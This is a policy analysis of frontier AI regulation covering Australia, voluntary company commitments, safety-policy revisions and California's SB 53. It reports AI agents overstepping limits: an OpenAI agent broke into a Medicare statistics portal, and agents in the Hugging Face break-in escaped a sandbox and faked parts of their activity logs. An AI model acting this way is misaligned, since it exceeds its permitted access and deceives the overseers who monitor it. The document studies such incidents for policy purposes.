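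The people who set a threshold may move it when a model reaches it. Companies can revise their own safety frameworks, and some have. A threshold in law is harder to move because a legislature has to change it in public, but the pressure on legislators will be greatest when the threshold is holding up a valuable product. If the law lets a regulator update the tests, it could let the regulator tighten the threshold quickly but require a published explanation and a delay before loosening it.

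### Sunset clauses

A trigger determines when a duty begins, and a sunset clause ends it on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A rule that proves useless should then lapse without a campaign to repeal it.

Legislators don't always use an expiry date to review the evidence. The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, when it was still too early, according to a study for the Justice Department, for a definitive judgement on its effects.

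An AI law could reduce both problems by requiring an independent review a year before it expires. The review would need evidence, so a sunset clause works best in a law that also requires incident reports and test results. Three years of these would give legislators far more evidence than they had when they passed the law.

### Australia's experiment with waiting

Australia has tried several of these approaches in quick succession. A consultation in 2023 drew about 500 submissions. In September 2024 the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing systems and keeping records. It also proposed making a nearly identical set compulsory for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models.

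The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, then argued for waiting. In August 2025 it recommended that the government pause the compulsory guardrails and regulate AI specifically only as "a last resort", according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. It said the government should first review existing laws for gaps. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Gradient Institute (2025), a research body, objected that the recommendations were "not about AI", because they applied general principles of good regulation. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argued that people could suffer significant harm while officials looked for gaps.

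The commission's view largely prevailed. The National AI Plan of December 2025 contained no standalone AI law, as Crivellaro reported in *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. In its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the commission welcomed the plan's reliance on existing laws. The government also abandoned a proposed advisory body of AI experts. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) criticised that decision and the plan's lack of substance in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*.

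The plan did create an AI Safety Institute to test models and share information. In the chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the government also promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed. But it hadn't decided what would trigger more regulation, and developers didn't have to tell it when something went wrong.

Something did go wrong early on 19 June 2026. An OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, make it possible to divide up the delay that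 followed:

| Stage | Days | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 | A duty to monitor agents |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 | A deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A proper contact point in government |

A duty to report within three days of discovery would have saved almost four weeks. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, or the final nine. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon.

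This supports a point Casper and colleagues make. For almost three months after the breach, Australian ministers could truthfully have said they had no evidence of an AI agent attacking a government system. They had none because no law required anyone to look for it or pass it on.

The 2024 guardrails probably wouldn't have stopped this agent, so the incident doesn't show that Australia should have adopted them. They were mainly about how companies build and use AI products, and the agent was an internal model at a company in California. By waiting, the government learned that it needed rules for development and a working channel for reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident's direct effects "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but a country that waits can't count on its first incident doing so little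 harm.

On 15 July, almost two months before OpenAI's email, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in *AI in Australia's interests* that the government would put national AI standards into law early in 2027, so the breach was not the reason Australia decided to legislate. SBS described the announcement as a shift away from the government's earlier light touch, but it was mostly about artists' rights and data centres' use of power and water. Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), so public discussion continued while officials worked on the law.

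The breach changed what the law was for. By 25 September the government was considering compulsory reporting of security breaches (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method, and that the government's own procedures, designed to handle malicious attacks, were unsuited to an incident like this.

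On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. The planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia and would require security controls during both development and use, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to notify the government quickly of incidents, including misaligned behaviour, and the AI Safety Institute would test their models independently. Ministers are also considering making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. It is still unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any existing Australian law.

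The government has yet to specify the penalties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has raised the more basic problem that the plan doesn't explain where the government will find people capable of testing the models.

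## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Australia is writing binding standards for frontier companies, but in the United States, where most of those companies have their headquarters, the federal government still relies mainly on what they promise. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Developers know their own systems better than any official does.
2. Reputation, customers and the risk of lawsuits give developers reasons to be careful.
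3. A company can revise a promise in weeks, while a law can take years.
4. Public scrutiny makes it costly to break a promise.

If all four are true, a law would add delay and paperwork but little safety.

The premise that developers know their models best is mostly true, but it proves less than it seems to. An OpenAI team saw early signs of the trouble that led to the Hugging Face break-in, yet the company failed to prevent it. Developers are also less sure about their models than outsiders might expect. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, it admitted that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful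 models were available by the time the studies ended. A developer's knowledge is a good reason to have the developer run tests, but a weaker reason to let the developer alone decide what the results mean.

The remaining premises are about how companies behave, and researchers have been able to observe that since 2023.

### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises at the White House. They said they would have people try to make their models misbehave before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, and mark AI-generated sound and images. They would also report publicly on what their models could do, research the risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to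 check whether the companies kept their promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They checked each of the 16 companies against these indicators, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

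The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The results also varied a lot between promises:

| Promise | Average score | Behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Many of the companies make neither; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
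| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments (one indicator) | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored, through their testing agreements |

(Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for model weights, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so the scores do not show that companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, and a company might reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its model weights, since the details would help thieves. Some promises also barely applied to the companies that made them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies, several of which do little model development of their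 own, averaged 41%.

In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they also do to advertise those models. Wang and colleagues could not tell how much of the good behaviour would have happened without the promises. But they established that, 17 months after the first companies signed, the public could verify only about half of what the companies had said they would do, which is a problem for the premise about scrutiny.

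### The Seoul commitments

Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would stay below them, and publish both in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later.

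By the deadline, most of the original 16 companies had not done everything they promised, according to The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group. By the end of the year, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026. The commitments carried no penalty, so these companies faced only some bad publicity for missing the deadline by more than a year.

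The deadline may still have helped. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that more than half of the 12 frameworks appeared in 2025, although companies were also preparing for new European rules.

A company can publish a safety framework that does not constrain what it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted all of its rivals' best practices would have scored 54%. Much of the wording was so vague that outsiders couldn't predict what a company would do in a crisis, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

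Some companies have also been slow to keep promises to governments. At the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI safety institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute's access later improved.

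### Grading the companies

Scorecards are the most organised form of public scrutiny. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI, was a D+ (Future of Life Institute). The reviewers used evidence up to 3 June, so the grades don't take the Hugging Face break-in into account.

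Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their weights, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. This objection has some force for ordinary business uses, but it doesn't address users who want to remove the controls.

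The overall grades therefore depend a good deal on who is grading. Readers can more easily check the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

Transparency seems to have declined as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall is because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored highest, at 95, but it is one of the companies that never published a proper framework for severe risks, so a company can be very open about its data and still say little about how it would handle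 a catastrophe.

It is unclear whether bad grades change anything. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now answer it, whereas hardly any were interested at first. He is not a neutral judge of his own index, but companies at least seem to care about their grades.

### How companies rewrote their own rules

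Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It relied on trigger rules, with a promise to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out what changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
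| Protecting weights from hackers who work for states | A future duty for Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Loosely defined higher safety levels | A public roadmap of goals, which are not firm commitments |
| Reporting | Mainly documents about individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

The company kept its existing safeguards, including those against biological weapons, but weakened its promises for later, more dangerous models.

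Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the planned safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Its main argument was that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind careless ones. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would have been so expensive.

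The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this exception to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

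Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep. Their argument is a fair defence of Anthropic but a weak case for relying on promises, because the company withdrew this one as its models were approaching the point where keeping it might have required sacrifices.

Other companies have made similar changes. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models it uses internally, but the Future of Life Institute reviewers found it unclear who, apart from the company's executives, could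 halt a deployment. Frameworks now cover more dangers than they did in 2023, but they contain weaker promises to stop.

Voluntary commitments also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Supporters of voluntary commitments are right that no legislature could revise a law that often, and some of the revisions probably improved the policy. But a company can weaken a commitment within a few weeks, just as it can strengthen one, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

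### A threshold and a pause

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in documents for its planned share offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. American law punishes companies that mislead investors in share offering documents, so Anthropic could be punished if its statement about this voluntary policy was misleading.

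Meeting the threshold required Anthropic, under its own rules, to keep logs of all critical development work and have an outsider review its risk report, among other things. The rules did not require a pause, but on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

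OpenAI paused in August under a policy that required it to, and Anthropic paused after deleting that requirement from its own policy. This is evidence for the premise that companies have their own reasons to be careful. It also suggests that a policy's wording may matter less than who runs the company and what they believe. But Anthropic can end its pause whenever it likes, and withholding models from the public does not by itself make training safer. That summer's incidents began during training.

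### What the promises achieved

Twelve frontier companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, up from none before September 2023. Some frameworks led to safeguards. Anthropic says its policy made it build the filters it switched on in May 2025, which block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some rivals have since installed similar filters. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later required frameworks by law, which would have been harder if no company had tried writing one.

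Outside testing by the American and British government institutes also grew out of agreements. Embedded evaluators go further by working inside a company for weeks or months, as bank examiners do at banks. They can talk to staff and see unreleased models. METR used such a stay to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which no outsider could have done from public information. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. A public inspector would also have to keep some information secret, but the company would not normally decide which information.

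Anthropic has so far kept some of its newer, softer promises. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal almost three months early, although Anthropic itself set the goal, chose the test and judged the result. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways round its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme.

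### The competition problem

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause pledge resembles a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between testing a model fully and cutting corners to release it sooner. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A and then for B:

| | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

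If B tests fully, A gets 4 by cutting corners and only 3 by testing. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and only 1 by testing. Cutting corners is better by 1 in both cases. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 2, although both would rather have 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to test doesn't solve it unless breaking the promise costs something. Testing becomes the better choice when:

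chance of being found out × loss if found out > 1

The loss can include fines, damages and customers who leave. If outsiders would notice a broken commitment half the time, any loss above 2 is enough to deter it, but if they would notice one time in 20, the loss has to exceed 20. Vague promises and secret tests are harmful because they make outsiders less likely to notice. By the same formula, a law need not supply the whole expected penalty. If reputation and the fear of lawsuits already produce an expected penalty of 0.8, an inspector who raises the chance of detection by a third would bring it to about 1.07 and change the decision.

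Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that no developer had yet paused alone while careless rivals continued. It also argues that society would lose if a responsible company fell behind. The game counts only the company's own loss, which a company in a race can easily mistake for a loss to society.

The game underestimates how likely companies are to keep their commitments if customers or investors punish carelessness quickly. Suppose hospitals and banks refuse to buy a badly tested model, so that a developer that cuts corners while the other tests gets a payoff of 2.5 rather than 4. Each developer then prefers to test as long as it expects the other to do so. A joint promise like the White House accord could then work without any penalty, because the companies need only reassurance about one another. The same is true if they think one company's disaster would ruin them all.

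Companies also meet again and again. Suppose each developer tests for as long as the other does, and cuts corners for ever once the other has cheated. Let w be how much a company values each round compared with the one before. Honest testing is then at least as good as cheating if:

3 ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 4 + 2w ÷ (1 − w)

This holds when w is at least one half. A company that cares about its future can therefore keep its promise out of self-interest, as long as its rivals would notice cheating. But w also depends on whether there will be another round. If a company thinks there is a 60% chance that the next model will decide the race, its w can't be above 0.4, which is too low for self-interest to make it keep its promise. People who expect superintelligence within a few years therefore have more reason than others to distrust voluntary restraint.

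The game doesn't predict the pauses of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic held back although no law required it and their rivals hadn't promised to do the same. But a company with a lead may lose little from a short pause. A pause by a company that was behind would be stronger evidence against the game.

### Lessons from the chemical industry

American chemical companies tried something similar after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt, with more than 100 management practices for safety and the environment. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme set no limits on pollution, companies assessed their own progress, and through the 1990s the association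 expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced its members' toxic emissions. They used official emissions records from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began and improved no faster afterwards. Some estimates suggest that members improved more slowly, but King and Lenox were cautious about this result because it disappeared under a stricter method.

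Over the same ten years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Any member could have cited its cleaner factories as proof that Responsible Care was working, and only the comparison with non-members showed that it wasn't. Nobody has made such a comparison for AI commitments, and it would be difficult because nearly all the leading developers have signed voluntary commitments of some kind.

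Later research on pollution has also been unfavourable to the programme, but a study of accidents found a benefit. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that taking part prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

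A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, AI companies should be most likely to keep commitments to prevent harm to themselves, such as the theft of a valuable model, and least likely to keep commitments to prevent harm that mainly affects others, such as a user making a pathogen.

Responsible Care may also have weakened the reputational pressure on chemical companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company did less damage to the others after the industry set up this self-regulatory programme. This benefited members, but if investors worry less about companies that belong to a scheme, each company has less to fear from the others' carelessness.

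King concluded that successful schemes need impartial checks, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect of certification on accidents. Perhaps the members had already made the easy improvements. But the result should worry anyone who expects the White House accord to work mainly because its six signatories will hire auditors.

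## What binding rules have achieved in California and the European Union

Supporters of binding rules expect a law to work where Responsible Care and its outside certifiers did not. They claim that companies will do things to comply with a law that they wouldn't do to keep a promise, that officials can write duties to fit the danger, and that authorities can catch and punish violators. California and the European Union have the most experience with such laws for frontier AI, but that experience is still short. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and the EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until that August.

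### The bill that California rejected

The California legislature passed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a way to shut the model down. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

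Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when a small, specialised one might be just as dangerous. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his warning that this focus "could give the public a false sense of security". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and the government would check them.

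State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed much of this advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The new law has no audit or shutdown requirements. It still singles out the largest models, which was Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. He probably found SB 53 easier to accept because it required much less of companies.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These companies must:

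- publish a safety framework, explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft, and then follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
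- refrain from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger, and give them an anonymous way to report it within the company.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

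The final amendments weakened the bill. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies keep their assessments of internal use out of public view. They also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the result, arguing that a law that mainly requires disclosure gives companies room to experiment while the state collects the information it needs.

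### Old habits and new duties

SB 53 mostly requires the companies it covers to do what they were already doing. The largest developers already had safety frameworks and routinely released a "system card", a document describing a new model and its test results. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a company can include the report SB 53 requires in that document. Several of the companies that broke their Seoul promise to publish a framework, such as Zhipu, MiniMax and Inflection, appear to earn far less than $500 million a year, so SB 53 does not require them to publish one.

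The duty to follow the framework is a bigger change. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without following its own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied any violation, arguing that its framework required the disputed safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The state does not appear to have penalised the company.

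Even when the attorney general enforces this duty, it is only as strong as the framework, which the company writes. A company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and California had no legal ground to object. The law may even encourage vaguer frameworks, because a precise promise now creates legal risk, although nobody has shown that companies have responded this way.

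Still, requiring companies to state their own rules and follow them is a reasonable first step when officials don't know enough to write better ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The summaries of internal risk are probably SB 53's clearest addition. Before it, no American law required frontier developers to report regularly to a government on the dangers of models they had not released. Developers are now supposed to submit a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they have made any company more careful.

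### The incident that SB 53 missed

The Hugging Face break-in was the first major test of whether California's legislators had written duties that fit the danger. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena explain why it might not. The law recognises four types of incident:

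| What a company must report | Did it happen in the break-in? |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Disputed |

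Under this definition, if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it.

Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet parts of the fourth description but were unsure it met all of them. For example, OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion for tests arguably does not apply. They wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that METR later found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to prove. But METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had given the state's view. OpenAI could still argue that an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage did not show a much higher risk of catastrophe.

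Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but he has a good case. The bill would have required incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so lawyers might have had much the same argument. The bill's compulsory audits might have mattered more, because an auditor could have spotted the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

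Legislators had considered broader wording and removed it, so the gap doesn't show that they were unable to foresee such an incident. Companies helped to weaken a law that would have applied to them, and more evidence alone may not solve that problem.

The definition of a frontier model may have become outdated even faster. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them were among the most capable models in the world. If the law counts operations as Kaplan does, Anthropic does not have to report to California when it releases these models, though it voluntarily publishes long system cards.

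California's Department of Technology must review such definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this arrangement and calls for agencies to have the power to set standards themselves, and for a duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 contains no such duty, so a company that published a frank account of a dangerous model could release the model without breaking this law.

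OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but changed its position after the break-in. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company now wants the law to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity while developers train and test their models. OpenAI was already spending heavily on both, so such a law would cost it less than it would cost rivals that had not started. But the proposal does address the stage of development at which the break-in happened.

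### Who would notice a breach

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee in the state assembly, said at the August hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law does not require any agency to inspect developers. The emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can go to court, but both depend largely on what companies tell them.

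Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap. The law protects employees whose work concerns these risks, so it might not cover an engineer on another team who found a problem by chance, or a contractor hired to test models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed this protection. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous decision may be legal.

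By 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must start publishing an anonymised annual summary of the incidents that companies report, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The first summary may contain very little because the law defines an incident narrowly.

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step". They see it as an answer to the evidence dilemma because it produces information for later laws. The remaining tasks they list include improving California's capacity to evaluate models, making sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. These are large gaps in a system meant to provide verification, and its first year offers more evidence of trust than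 of verification. The report's contributors know the law well, but some are close to it. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the emergency office, and an adviser to the project now works for OpenAI.

California has mainly used older and broader laws to investigate AI companies. In January 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexual images of people without their consent. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that he was setting up an AI accountability programme. In September he announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, says that he was watching whether AI companies obeyed state laws, including those on consumer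 protection, data security and privacy. In a binding 2025 agreement with Bonta, OpenAI accepted security commitments in return for his approval of its restructuring. For now, that agreement may give him more power over OpenAI than SB 53 does.

In September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading AI companies to agree on a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three are state legislators, and two had written their states' frontier AI laws, so the request suggests that they did not expect those laws to be enough in the short term.

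### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, would originally have forbidden the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from California's law in three useful ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, a company can be fined up to $3 million for a repeated violation, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and can write detailed rules.

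The office could correct the weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in SB 53. But New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, as did Illinois in SB 315, so all three states have the same gap. A shorter deadline is of little use if an incident doesn't have to be reported at all. Trump's efforts to override state AI laws could also stop the office before it has done much.

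### Europe's duties and its voluntary code

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also add equally capable models trained with less computation. The lower threshold and the Commission's power to add models make the law less likely to miss a powerful model trained with little computation.

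A company must notify the Commission when it is developing such a model. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, and the law does not specify, for example, how much testing is enough.

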